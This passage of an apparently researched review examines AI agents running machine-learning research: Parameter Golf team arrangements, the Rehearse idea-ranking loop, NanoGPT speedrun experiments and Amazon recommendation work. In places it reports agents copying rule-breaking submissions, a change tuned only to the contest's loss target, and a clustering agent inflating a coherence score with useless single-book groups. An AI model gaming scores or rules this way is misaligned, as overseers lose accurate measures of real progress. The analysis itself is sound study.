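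Later agents used that time to train on more text. Trial 20 raised CORE to 0.2029, the largest single step. Trial 24 increased the text again, and trial 25 reached 0.2241. The training text grew from about 12 tokens per parameter to 100 and then to 130. In trial 156 an agent added a learned adjustment for each token in the vocabulary, which brought the score to 0.2244. That last step is far too small to distinguish from chance, since seven identical runs of Karpathy's 24-layer model differed by as much as 0.0165.

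This is a good example of agents building on each other's results, but the faster attention probably doesn't explain all the extra text. The final run used nearly 11 times as much text as the first within 90 minutes. At the final run's speed, the first run's text would take only about eight minutes. A 12-layer run normally takes around five minutes, according to *nanochat*. Unless the slow attention routine made the whole program about 11 times slower, which seems unlikely, the starting program left much of its 90 minutes unused.

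The 38.7% therefore comes mostly from training for longer. Someone could have got a good part of it by raising one number, the amount of text per parameter, until the run filled the time allowed. Ning and colleagues don't report such a run, though it is the obvious comparison. The fixed depth mattered too. Karpathy's 24-layer model matched GPT-2 after 99 minutes on the same kind of machine, only nine minutes more than the agents had.

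### Four teams with 200 trials each

Parameter Golf is the only task with controls. Ning and colleagues compared the first 200 trials of the main run with three other arrangements. In one, ten agents shared the record but all had the same instructions. In another, a single agent did everything. The last kept the ten specialists but hid all earlier trials from them except the current best program and its score.

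| Arrangement | Best score | Gain | Changes kept | Distinct ideas | Over the scoring time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists | 1.0731 | 0.73% | 16 | 135 | 19% |
| Ten identical agents | 1.0745 | 0.60% | 10 | 41 | 59% |
| One agent | 1.0754 | 0.52% | 14 | 62 | not given |
| Ten specialists, no record | 1.0774 | 0.33% | 3 | 122 | 61.5% |

The order fits the idea that both memory and divided roles help. But Ning and colleagues ran each arrangement only once, and two runs of the same arrangement would also have differed.

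Under the contest's rules, a new record had to beat the old one by 0.005 nats with strong statistical evidence, for which three runs were typically enough, as Runpod's *OpenAI's Parameter Golf* explains. At 3.7 bytes per token, 0.005 nats is about 0.002 bits per byte. The specialists beat the identical agents by only 0.0014 bits per byte, which would not have counted as a new record.

That margin accounts for noise in the score, but the result also depends on luck in what the search tries. When Ferreira and colleagues repeated their search with Claude Opus 4.6 editing code, the final scores had a standard deviation of about a fifth of the average gain. If the same proportion holds here, each of these results has a standard deviation of about 0.0015, and the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 0.002. The effect of hiding the record, 0.0043, is then about two standard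 deviations, which is decent evidence that memory helps. The effect of divided roles is well under one standard deviation, and the specialists' lead over the single agent, 0.0022, is about one, so neither is convincing.

The other columns offer only partial clues to why the scores differ. Scoring the starting program already took close to the ten minutes allowed, so even a slight slowdown could disqualify a change. Ning and colleagues argue that agents without the record kept hitting this limit because they couldn't see how close the current program was to it. But the ten identical agents had the record and hit the limit almost as often. Specialists may propose fewer slow changes, or their run may have happened to adopt a faster version early on, which would have made every later trial less likely to exceed the limit.

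To count distinct ideas, Ning and colleagues grouped the written hypotheses by similarity of wording. If a share $p_i$ of the trials falls in group $i$, the effective number of ideas is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big),$$

which is 200 if all 200 hypotheses differ and 1 if they are all alike. Dividing the roles clearly made the proposals more varied, as one would expect when the instructions send each agent to a different part of the code. Variety alone didn't produce good scores, though. The specialists without a record had nearly as many distinct ideas as those with one and finished last, while the identical agents had the fewest and finished second.

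A team's clearest advantage is speed. Ten specialists completed 18 trials an hour, compared with about two for the single agent, so 200 trials took roughly 11 hours for the team and 88 for the single agent.

Shared results can also spread mistakes. The public submissions to Parameter Golf served as a kind of common memory, and OpenAI reports that agents sometimes copied entries that had scored unusually well by breaking the rules, then continued with the same invalid approach.

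### 45 improvements in 1,197 trials

Across the three main runs, the agents kept 45 changes, or 3.8% of trials. Another 592 trials gave a valid score that was no better, and the remaining 560 crashed, broke a limit or failed in some other way.

Some failures were useful. In trial 587 of Parameter Golf, an agent added a penalty to the updates the model makes while being scored. The rules allow a model to learn from a piece of the test text once it has been scored on that piece. The result was promising, but the file was 2,056 bytes too large. The record included the exact excess, and by trial 596 an agent had got the same idea under the size limit, scoring 1.07225.

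By a strict count, 157 trials, or 13.1%, concerned architecture. Ning and colleagues give this as a lower bound on how often the agents went beyond adjusting numbers, since other specialists sometimes rewrote the program's structure too. But the count includes every trial by an architecture specialist, and people had assigned architecture to one of the ten specialists on Parameter Golf and one of the five on each of the other tasks. If all specialists had taken equal turns, architecture would have made up 12.5% of the trials. The 13.1% is therefore very weak evidence of what agents choose to work on when left to themselves.

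Ning and colleagues write that the agents "combine and transfer known techniques", and that none of the proposals was as new as the original Transformer. Most human research doesn't meet that standard either. Still, the final Parameter Golf program kept the overall design that contestants had built and changed a few of its parts.

The main Parameter Golf run and the NanoChat-D12 run each used at most 2,400 GPU-hours, or about $7,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. The image task used fewer than ten GPU-hours. These figures exclude the cost of the language model and all the preliminary work.

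Returns also fell sharply in Parameter Golf, where the first 200 trials produced 89% of the total gain. The other 700 trials added 20 improvements that together lowered the score by only 0.0009 bits per byte. They averaged about 0.00005 each, which is far too small to confirm with a single run.

### Comparing ideas before running one

*Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) found a similar decline in public logs from AutoSOTA, a system whose agents try to improve the code behind published machine-learning papers. In the first two iterations, 70% of the changes improved the score. From the sixth iteration on, only 43% did, and the average gain from a successful change had fallen from 3.6% to 0.3%. Multiplying the success rate by the average gain gives an expected gain per trial of about 2.5% early on and 0.13% later, a drop of nearly 95%. Most of that drop comes from the gains getting smaller rather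 than rarer. Some of the late successes are probably due to luck.

Ji and Ding tested whether a language model could pick out the better ideas before anyone tried them in a training run. They used the logs to make 366 pairs of proposed changes with known results. In most pairs, one change had worked and the other hadn't, and both had started from the same version of the program. Ji and Ding showed the model both proposals and the reasoning behind them, but not the results, and asked it to choose the better one. They asked twice, with the order reversed the second time, and counted an answer only if it stayed the same.

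With no memory of earlier attempts, the model was right in 82.8% of its answers early in a run. Once the program included three or more successful changes, that fell to 56.9%, barely better than chance, even though the model gave a consistent answer slightly more often. Ji and Ding then showed it earlier attempts similar to each proposal, with one line per attempt describing the change and whether it worked. Accuracy on the late pairs rose to 83.5%. The model now gave a consistent answer to 77% of these pairs instead of 85%, but this accounts for little of the improvement. If the pairs without a consistent answer were decided at random, the share of correct choices would still rise from 56% to 76%.

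The model was less accurate when shown the whole history, at 70.8%, and almost as accurate when shown a summary, at 80.9%. Adding the reasons for earlier failures lowered accuracy slightly. At Carnegie Mellon, such details had helped an agent repair a promising idea, so the best record for fixing a change may differ from the best record for choosing between two changes.

Rehearse uses this in a loop. At each step, the agent proposes five ideas, the model compares every pair in both orders, and the idea with the most wins gets the training run. Ji and Ding tested it on nanochat with 100 runs of 30 minutes each, and repeated every version with five seeds.

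| How the loop chooses the next run | Average improvement in bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Propose one idea and run it | 7.1% |
| Propose five ideas and run the first | 6.9% |
| Propose five, compare them and run the winner | 8.4% |
| The same, with a memory of similar attempts | 10.7% |

More ideas did not help without a way to choose between them. Comparing ideas added 1.3 percentage points over the plain loop for the same number of training runs, and memory added another 2.3. The version with memory beat the version without it on all five seeds, which would happen about 3% of the time if memory made no difference.

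After 30 runs, Rehearse had improved the score by 8.9% and the plain loop by 3.3%. Rehearse took this early lead largely because it found a smaller batch size sooner. Reducing the batch size had also produced the biggest gain in Karpathy's first sessions.

Ji and Ding also compared Rehearse with the plain loop on two other tasks, again with five seeds each. On CIFAR-10, accuracy improved by 2.9% with Rehearse and 2.1% with the plain loop. On ETTh1, a forecasting task, the error fell by 54% with Rehearse and 40% with the plain loop. They didn't test comparison without memory on these tasks, so it's unclear which of the two helped.

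The ETTh1 runs also show the risk of running each control only once. The plain loop reduced the error by 31% to 60%, depending on the seed. On one seed it beat Rehearse by nearly ten percentage points, and anyone who had run only that seed would have concluded that comparing ideas makes results worse.

The equal budgets count only training runs. Each Rehearse step also needs 20 calls to the language model for the comparisons, which add little to a 30-minute training run but would matter more in a loop with five-minute trials.

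## The NanoGPT speedrun: agents and people on the same public contest

An agent's changes are hard to judge without knowing how far people would have got from the same starting program. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun, Keller Jordan's public contest in fast training, have worked on one program since May 2024. The code and timing of every record are public, so anyone can start an agent from an old record and compare its progress with what people did next.

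### Seconds on one track, steps on the other

On the main track, contestants compete to write the program that most quickly trains a language model to a loss of 3.28 nats per token on unseen web text, using eight H100 GPUs. At that loss, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token is $e^{-3.28}$, or about 4%. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that the rules fix the hardware and the target but leave the training recipe open, so contestants may change the architecture, the optimiser and the low-level code that runs on the chips. The first program took 45 minutes to train a network of 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2.

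Even the software version affects the training time. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists every record since January 2025. One of them came from installing a newer version of PyTorch, the library that runs the training, and cut the time by 2.4%. Jordan, in *modded-nanogpt*, recommends a container with fixed software versions for precise timing.

The optimiser track counts training steps (updates of all the parameters) instead of seconds. The network and the training text stay fixed, and contestants may change only the optimiser, the schedules (how settings such as the learning rate change during training), the initial parameters and some other hyperparameters. The search space is much narrower than on the main track, though contestants may still write any optimiser. An optimiser isn't penalised for taking longer per step, so the recipe that needs the fewest steps could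 easily take more time overall than its rivals.

Most entries on the optimiser track build on Muon, an optimiser that came out of the speedrun itself. An ordinary update to a matrix of parameters tends to be large in a few directions and tiny in the rest. Muon evens this out. Write the update as

$$G = U\,\mathrm{diag}(s_1, s_2, \dots)\,V^\top,$$

where each singular value $s_i$ is the size of the update in one independent direction. Muon scales the matrix down and then pushes every $s_i$ towards 1. Finding the singular values exactly would be slow, so it repeatedly applies a polynomial that changes them without computing them. The version in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* uses

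$$p(s) = 2s - 1.5s^3 + 0.5s^5.$$

A singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.20, 0.39, 0.69, 0.97 and then 1.00, so after five rounds the weak direction gets as large an update as the strong ones.

### Where the 31-fold speed-up came from

By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records on the main track and cut the time from 45 to 1.43 minutes. With the help of Claude Code, METR classified each record by how original it was and where the idea came from.

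Ideas imported directly from a paper or software library made training 6.7 times as fast. Ideas that contestants adapted with significant changes made it another 3.0 times as fast, and ideas invented in the contest another 1.6 times. Successive speed-ups multiply, so a fair comparison uses their logarithms, which attribute 55% of the progress to imports, about a third to adaptations and about a seventh to inventions.

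Obvious changes also produced most of the speed-up. Those that METR rated shallow or moderate account for a factor of about 21, and the deep ideas and breakthroughs for only about 1.5. One of the largest gains, a 30% speed-up, came mostly from switching to FlexAttention, a newly released part of PyTorch. Muon was the only breakthrough METR named, and the developers of large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 also adopted it.

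Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones, because the early contestants were still catching up with published research. An agent that could only apply published techniques might therefore have made much of the early progress, but it would find progress harder now. METR's classification covers only ideas that worked, and two prolific contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

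Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person. The table combines METR's descriptions with the times in Brunborg's list.

| Record | AI system | Main change | Cut in training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | Work shared better between GPUs, and better gates on connections that skip layers | 1.2% |
| 60 | Locus | Faster code for computing the loss | 0.9% |
| 69 | Aster | Better use of memory in low-level code | 0.5% |
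| 72 | Station | Higher minimum learning rate, shorter passages early in training | 1.3% |

*Aster* (2026) reports a larger gain for its own system, from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight iterations. By the time Aster's changes entered the list, other contestants had already reached 92.1 seconds, partly by tuning low-level code themselves, and the changes cut only another 0.4 seconds. Gains in a contest like this don't simply add up when several contestants find the same inefficiency.

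Together the four records cut the time by 3.8%. They make up 9% of the records between numbers 32 and 77 but 6% of the progress on the logarithmic scale. METR rated all four shallow or moderate and found no inventions among them. That is weak evidence of a limit, since four randomly chosen later records would include no invention about 20% of the time. Station also found that the compiled code silently ignored a setting, which people had missed for months.

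A fifth AI gain was larger, at 3.0%. In June 2026 Yiping Wang reported, in a post listed on Backlist's *@ypwang61* page, that a system from the company Recursive had lowered the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. Brunborg's list has no entry with that time, so the change may have been added later with other changes, or not at all.

Researchers can't tell from successful entries how often agents fail or how much a person steered them. They have to run the agents themselves to find out.

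### From repeating old records to spending $10,000

In 2025 agents had trouble even repeating what people had already done. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* set 19 tasks, each of which gave an agent the program behind one record and asked it to reach the next. Agents using models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled even when they were given hints, which ranged from pseudocode to a paper-like description of the improvement.

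Intology, the company behind Locus, later tested whether agents could make progress on their own. In *NanoGPT-Bench*, Codex, Claude Code and Karpathy's autoresearch recovered 9.3% of the progress people had made. According to Prime Intellect, each agent had about 2.7 days on eight H100s without internet access, and the human progress covered five months. The agents spent most of their computation tuning hyperparameters. Claude Code and autoresearch considered changes to the algorithm more often than Codex did, but usually avoided implementing them.

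In July 2026, METR gave six models much larger budgets, up to $10,000 each over five days with 32 H100s, and started them from record 78, which takes 85.56 seconds. It then reran each apparent improvement more than 40 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had reported progress, but in the reruns their final programs were no faster than the one they started from. Claude Opus 4.8 cut the time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%.

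To compare these gains with people's, METR interviewed the two contributors and estimated that each 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. It also calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and people would achieve the same gain. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the same money. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. With the full $10,000, people would have gained about 4%.

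The human cost is the weakest part of this calculation. If a 1% improvement cost $1,000, the horizons would fall to $120 and $160, and if it cost $10,000, they would rise to $14,400 and $9,400. METR also left out the contributors' spending on GPUs, but at about $300 per record, this makes little difference.

METR asked the speedrun's maintainer which of the agents' changes were good enough to adopt. The maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, which produced about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. One of the best came from Opus 4.8, which gave the last stage of training a larger share of the steps and could then drop 60 steps from the schedule. Another came from GPT-5.5, which measured where each step lost time and rewrote the code that loads the training text. The maintainer called this the "coolest one". One rejected change stopped updating part of the network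 when the loss came within about 0.001 of the target, which saved time in the contest but would be useless for a model with any other target.

The maintainer summed up the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 wrote about 650 versions of the program, most of them combinations of a few settings.

Agents also misread their own results. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) analysed 310 experiments from eight earlier agent runs on the speedrun. The agents were nearly always right when they saw no improvement, but when they saw one, the result beat the best version so far only 16% of the time. They later built on 91% of these apparent improvements. Some of the 84% that didn't beat the best version may still have improved on the version the agent had just edited, so they may not all be mistakes. But an agent that builds on so many apparent improvements will carry a lot of useless changes.

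### Ten thousand runs on the optimiser track

The largest experiment of spring 2026 took place on the optimiser track. Prime Intellect let Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 work for two weeks on otherwise idle computers (*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, 2026). The agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 H200-hours, which would cost around $42,000 at $3 an hour. Each run took about ten minutes on eight GPUs.

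Prime Intellect's log archive, *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, gives the number of runs in each stage. The best results in the next table are the fewest steps needed to reach the target.

| Stage | Claude Code, runs | Claude Code, best | Codex, runs | Codex, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 605 | 3,100 | 2,165 | 3,205 |
| New ideas only | 81 | No improvement | 254 | No improvement |
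| Second search | 459 | 3,040 | 2,729 | 3,037 |
| Third search | 1,059 | 2,930 | 3,076 | 2,950 |

The standard version of Muon needed 3,500 steps, and the best public record at the start was 3,225. By the third search, people had lowered the record to 2,990. Claude Code's 2,930 beat that by 60 steps, or 2%, with about a fifth of the runs.

The agents could read other contestants' submissions throughout, so they didn't do this alone. The winning recipe relied on Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon by the contestant nilin. Claude Code found Contra-Muon only because Prime Intellect had to restart the agent, which then looked at the latest submissions. Neither agent reliably checked for new ones during a run. Codex had reached 3,296 steps before the two agents exchanged notes, and got down to 3,205 afterwards. Prime Intellect concluded that the agents are very good at tuning and at combining methods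 but need new human records to keep improving.

Its test of that conclusion was the stage in which every idea had to be new. Agents could not use known methods, combinations of them or changes of settings, and nothing they tried improved on the baseline. The result fits the conclusion, but the test was small, with 335 of the 10,428 runs (3%). The rule was also strict, and people would not do well under it either, since by METR's count two-thirds of the later records on the main track were not inventions.

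People also stepped in about 100 times, usually just to check progress but sometimes to restart agents, enforce the rules or redirect agents that had spent too long on one method. An important early intervention told the agents to keep improving after beating 3,500 steps, which their instructions already said. Claude Code often stopped and asked what to do next, against its instructions, and lost about 22 hours this way in the first search. Codex kept going but could spend hours varying the same few settings.

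Some of the agents' worst mistakes were in how they tested ideas. When they tried a new optimiser, they often kept the learning rate that suited the old one, then rejected the new one for doing badly. This is probably why they dismissed SOAP, an existing optimiser that rescales updates using statistics from earlier steps, in the first search. SOAP later became part of both agents' final recipes. The agents also kept adding components and rarely checked whether the old ones still helped. Only about 5% of the runs were spent on pruning, but one thorough round improved Claude Code's record by about 20 steps, a third of its final lead over people.

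### Eighteen models without the internet

In August 2026 Prime Intellect repeated the experiment with 18 models and no internet access. The company suspected that reading other people's submissions had made the agents less inventive. Each run used eight H200s, and the agent received the baseline program, the rules, and an instruction to keep lowering the number of steps.

An agent could claim a record only after training its recipe on eight fixed random seeds. The average loss had to be below 3.27859 instead of 3.28, a margin that a recipe exactly at the target would pass about once in a thousand attempts. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds, this means

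$$3.28 - 3.09\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{8}} = 3.27859, \qquad \text{so } \sigma \approx 0.0013.$$

This rule is much stricter than the single run per change in Karpathy's loop. It still leaves a small gap, because the eight seeds never change and an agent that submits many recipes can end up with one that happens to suit those seeds.

Prime Intellect scored each model by how much of the distance from the baseline to the best human result it covered. If the agent's best recipe needs $s$ steps, its share is

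$$\frac{3290 - s}{3290 - 2600}.$$

The upper end, 3,290 steps, is a tuned baseline from the public leaderboard. The lower end, 2,600, is the latest human claim, which the maintainers had not yet accepted. The next table lists the leading results and one lower-ranked result from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Share of the gap | Experiments | Days |
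|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 811 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 292 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3, best set-up | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | not given | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 427 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 963 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 185 | 1.1 |

The baseline and the human recipe, which mark the two ends of the scale, weren't held to quite the same rule. The leaderboard had accepted the baseline at 3,250 steps, but the baseline needed 40 more to pass Prime Intellect's stricter test. If the human recipe also needed 40 more, Fable 5's share would be about 87%. The human recipe may also draw on AI work, because Prime Intellect had published its agents' recipes in May and later contestants could build on them.

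Fable 5 also ran three times as long as Opus 5. After 24 hours, Fable 5 was 35 steps ahead, but two runs of the same model typically differ by 54 steps at that point, so the early lead could be chance. Time alone doesn't explain the final result, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol ran more experiments than Fable 5 over six days and covered less than half as much of the gap.

### What Fable 5 did with 811 experiments

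No model found a fundamentally new method, and nearly all of them came across the same useful ideas. The winning improvements were changes to the optimiser, all similar to published ones. Some rescaled the update by different amounts in different directions. Others put upper and lower limits on the size of the parameters and their updates, or kept the learning rate high for longer. Near the end of training, some recipes averaged the parameters over many steps, which smooths out random movement between steps.

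The better models differed mainly in how they ran experiments. When Fable 5 could no longer find a single change that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that each hurt the result alone but helped together. It also retested old ideas after the recipe had changed, and one late retest saved 31 steps. Opus 5 set a record by retuning a setting it had already tried under an older recipe. Kimi K3 removed two components that had produced its previous record, after a later change had made them useless.

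Weaker models often rejected a whole family of ideas after one seed, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 lost the same useful technique twice because of its own bugs.

Many of the agents also measured the noise themselves. Prime Intellect had deliberately given them an estimate that was slightly too high, and 62 of about 100 runs checked it. Another discovery helped more. In 42 runs, the agent found that repeating a recipe on the same seed also changes the loss, because the GPUs don't do their arithmetic in exactly the same order every time, but by much less than changing the seed does. It can therefore pay to compare two recipes on the same seed. If their losses on a shared seed have a correlation of $\rho$, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

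$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

With separate seeds, $\rho$ is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.0018. If $\rho$ were 0.9, the standard deviation would fall to 0.0006, a reduction that would take ten times as many runs with separate seeds. The advantage of sharing seeds shrinks when two recipes are so different that a lucky seed for one isn't lucky for the other.

Several agents tested ideas in small simulations before trying them in a training run. Kimi K3 searched for better coefficients for Muon's polynomial, because the existing ones left the singular values between 0.68 and 1.13. In high-precision arithmetic, its new polynomial brought them all within 0.1% of 1. Training then gave a slightly worse loss, 3.2890 instead of 3.2868, and Kimi K3 dropped the idea. Seed noise could explain such a small difference, but making the update more exact clearly didn't produce a large gain.

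### How far August revises May

The May conclusion that agents need human records looks wrong for the strongest models. Fable 5 finished 204 steps below the best result from May, and Opus 5 and Kimi K3 matched or beat that May result, all without reading any submissions. They also did much of the pruning and retesting that the May agents had neglected.

Much of the difference comes from newer models, as GPT-5.5's results show. In May, with access to human submissions, notes from Claude Code and more than 8,000 runs, it got down to 2,950 steps. In August, working alone and with 185 experiments, it got down only to 3,234. The two attempts differ in too many ways to measure how much the human records helped, but GPT-5.5 clearly still needed them.

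Cutting off the internet does not remove what a model learned in training. Prime Intellect's models had different cut-off dates for their training data, so some may have been trained on text about optimisers that was missing from the others' data. The August result therefore shows that Fable 5 could choose, combine and tune published ideas without help during the run. It does not change the May finding about new ideas, and Prime Intellect was again surprised by how few appeared. The company doesn't know whether the contest or the models are responsible. People also progress on this track mostly through variants of Muon, so it may have little room for anything else.

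### From 67.6 seconds to 6.7

On the main track, people had been making small gains for more than a year. METR found that no record between number 19 and April 2026 cut the time by more than 8%. Two later entries in Brunborg's list cut it from 67.56 to 39.9 seconds and then to 6.7 seconds.

The entry at 39.9 seconds combined at least six changes. One was a table with 84.6 million rows, in which the model looks up information about the last few tokens. Even with only two numbers per row, the table would hold more numbers than the whole network the contest began with. Another was sampled softmax, which early in training compares the correct next token with only a sample of the other tokens in the vocabulary, instead of all of them. Contestants also removed some of the layers, did more of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, changed the optimiser, and recorded the GPU's instructions for a whole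 training step so that the GPU could replay them without waiting for the CPU. The changes went in together, so we can't tell from the time alone how much each contributed.

Brunborg cut the time to 6.7 seconds in October 2026 by using the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle. These processors build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of training text, recording which tokens follow each n-gram, a sequence of $n$ tokens. As the model processes a passage, the program looks up the most recent tokens in the table and gives the model the most common continuations as hints. The model learns during training how much weight to give them. A long n-gram rarely has a match in the table, but when it does, the hint is usually right.

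This helps most with text that a small model has almost no chance of learning. The validation text includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that appear between one and five times in the 37 billion tokens. Without hints, a model's loss on passages like these is 3.4 to 4.6 nats, so it gives the correct token a probability of about 1% to 3%. With hints, the loss is 0.03 to 0.19 nats, and the probability is 83% to 97%. However, most of the total gain comes from more ordinary repetition, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

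A simple example shows why the hints save so much time. Suppose they lower the loss to 0.1 on a tenth of the tokens. The model can then reach an average of 3.28 with a loss of

$$\frac{3.28 - 0.1 \times 0.1}{0.9} \approx 3.63$$

on the rest. A network gets to 3.63 much sooner than to 3.28, because the loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

Brunborg's cut of 83.2% is slightly larger than the 81.4% that all the earlier records since January 2025 achieved together. Brunborg presents it as the new world record, but it becomes official only when the maintainers merge it, and they first have to decide what the contest is for. According to METR's summary, the rules allow any recipe that reaches the target on the given hardware, and Brunborg's program does. But much of the improvement comes from storing text, as does part of the improvement from the table in the 39.9-second entry.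 Muon was useful outside the contest because it made networks train faster.

The list describes the changes and not the contributors, so it doesn't show how much AI helped with either record. The agents in Prime Intellect's tests could not have made these changes, because they worked on the optimiser track, which fixes the network and the data. METR's agents worked on the main track, where the rules allowed both kinds of change, but they spent most of their budgets adjusting settings. The 38 people who had contributed by April 2026 had also left the processors idle.

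## Twelve weeks on Amazon's book recommendations: settings only, or the whole program

A trial in the speedrun lasts minutes and produces one number that every contestant accepts, but a trial in a company's recommendation system can take most of a day, and a better score doesn't always mean a better product. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of work on two parts of Amazon's book recommendations, with more than 220 experiments in loops modelled on Karpathy's. In one part, the agent could at first change only settings and architecture, and later it could rewrite the whole training program.

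### Recall@6 and weighted coherence

The first part, the embedding system, gives each book 128 numbers that act as its position in space. Books that the same customers buy should lie close together, so that Amazon can recommend a book's nearest neighbours. To score a set of positions, the evaluator uses purchases that it kept out of training. If a customer bought book $a_i$ and then book $b_i$, the score over $N$ such pairs is

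$$\text{Recall@6}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,b_i \text{ is among the six nearest neighbours of } a_i\,\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. A score of 3.79% means that the six neighbours include the next purchase about once in 26 tries. With tens of millions of books to choose from, six random picks would almost never include it.

The second part, the clustering system, gives each book a short sequence of codes, rather like a shelf mark. Books with the same first code form a broad group, and books that also share the second code form a narrower one. The main score is

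$$\text{weighted coherence} = 0.5\,L_1 + 0.3\,L_2 + 0.2\,L_3,$$

where $L_k$ is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of books that share their first $k$ codes. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The broad groups carry half the weight because customers meet them most often.

One trial of the embedding system took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs, while one trial of the clustering system took 6 to 52 minutes on a single GPU. An embedding trial used about 760 times as much compute as a clustering trial, so 150 clustering trials take about a fifth of the compute of one embedding trial.

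### From 3.73% to 6.90%

Amazon's engineers had already spent four engineer-weeks on the embedding system. The table shows the best Recall@6 that they and the agents reached.

| Who worked on it | What could change | Best Recall@6 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Whole program | 3.79% |
| One agent | Settings and architecture | 3.73% |
| One agent | Whole program | 4.17% |
| Agent and code checker | Whole program | 5.48% |
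| Agent, code checker and critic | Whole program | 6.90% |

The agent limited to settings and architecture did no better than the engineers, while the agents that could rewrite the whole program ended up 82% ahead of them. But the single agent gained only 0.44 percentage points when it got access to the whole program, 14% of the rise from 3.73% to 6.90%. The other 86% came after Chandran and colleagues added two helpers, one that repairs the code before each run and one that suggests a new direction when progress stalls.

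Crediting code access with only 14% would be just as misleading, because the helpers worked by changing code. The most useful suggestion, a new way of describing each book to the model, was not on any list of settings. The wider search space was probably necessary for most of the gain, but one agent alone made little use of it.

The stages also ran one after another in a single campaign, so later agents could draw on the notes of earlier ones and on all the previous trials. Chandran and colleagues argue that the single agent had stalled at 4.17% however many trials it ran, but they don't say how many it ran. A fair test would start all four agent arrangements from the same program with equal budgets. Even with only 20 trials per arrangement, run one after another, that would take about 47 days.

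The 6.90% is also the final model's highest score across purchases from 11 different dates. Its average was 6.18%, with a standard deviation of 0.28 points, and the other ten dates averaged 6.11%. The agents probably used the best date to choose between programs, in which case part of that date's lead over the others comes from selection. The 6.18% average is 63% higher than the engineers' 3.79%. The engineers' program may also have scored differently on different dates, but Chandran and colleagues report only one score for it.

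Midway through the campaign, the agent also fixed a coverage problem without being asked. The purchase data linked only about 17% of the books to any other book, and the engineers' program left out the rest. While testing an unrelated loss function, the agent added a small network that places the missing books according to their text, and coverage rose 5.8-fold. It could do this because people had included statistics about the data in its instructions. This is a good example of an agent doing more than raising the score it was given, but it's unclear why the change was kept. Under the published rule, a program is kept only if it raises Recall@6 by a set margin, and this change didn't raise it.

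### A coherence score that rose as the groups became useless

In the clustering system, the agent could change hyperparameters and the architecture of the encoder, the network that processes a book's embedding before it is converted into codes. It could not rewrite the training script. People changed the task between phases.

| Phase | What people changed first | Best weighted coherence |
|---|---|---|
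| Hand-tuned, 2 to 3 days | | 0.348 |
| 1 | Nothing | 0.691 |
| 2 | More data, and a second target for genre purity | 0.692 |
| 3 | Embeddings based on book content only | 0.633 |
| 4 | Embeddings based on content and customer behaviour | 0.735 |

Nearly nine-tenths of the overall gain came in the first phase, from settings and encoder changes that the agent found by itself. The same kind of search had achieved nothing in the embedding system. The most likely reason is the starting point, since the engineers had spent days on the recommendation system and weeks on the embedding system.

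The later phases are harder to compare. Coherence measures similarity between embeddings, and people had changed the embeddings, so the scores are on a different scale unless the evaluator kept using the old ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, addressed a similar problem at YouTube. Their agents compare losses directly when they change the optimiser or the architecture. When they change the reward, which defines what the model should learn to predict, they use measures that don't depend on the loss.

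Part of the gain in coherence may not be an improvement. Each level of the code has a codebook, the list of codes it can use, and a bigger codebook splits the books into more and smaller groups. With 256 codes per level, for example, three levels allow $256^3$ (about 16.8 million) groups, more than one per book in a catalogue of ten million. Books in a tiny group are nearly always alike, so coherence rises even though a customer who opens a group containing one book has nothing to browse.

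The agent found that it could raise coherence this way, and the deeper levels broke up into single-book groups. Chandran and colleagues responded by restricting the number of levels, adding a measure of how usable the groups were, and explaining in the instructions what each measure was for. A larger codebook contributed to the jump to 0.691, so some of that first doubling may also come from smaller groups.

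The agent never questioned the score, and it couldn't have changed it because the evaluator was off limits. It followed the formula honestly, but the formula poorly described a useful catalogue. This is a different problem from a model memorising the evaluation answers, which can also make a score misleading.

No configuration in 15 runs met the targets for coherence, genre purity and group size at once. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the conflict between these targets is structural, but they have shown only that the agent found no solution among the settings and encoders it was allowed to change. People then designed a processing step outside the model to deal with the conflict. Chandran and colleagues say the agent could never have proposed this step, but neither could a person limited to the same changes.

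### What went wrong, and how often

Chandran and colleagues counted four further kinds of failure, all of which occurred in both systems.

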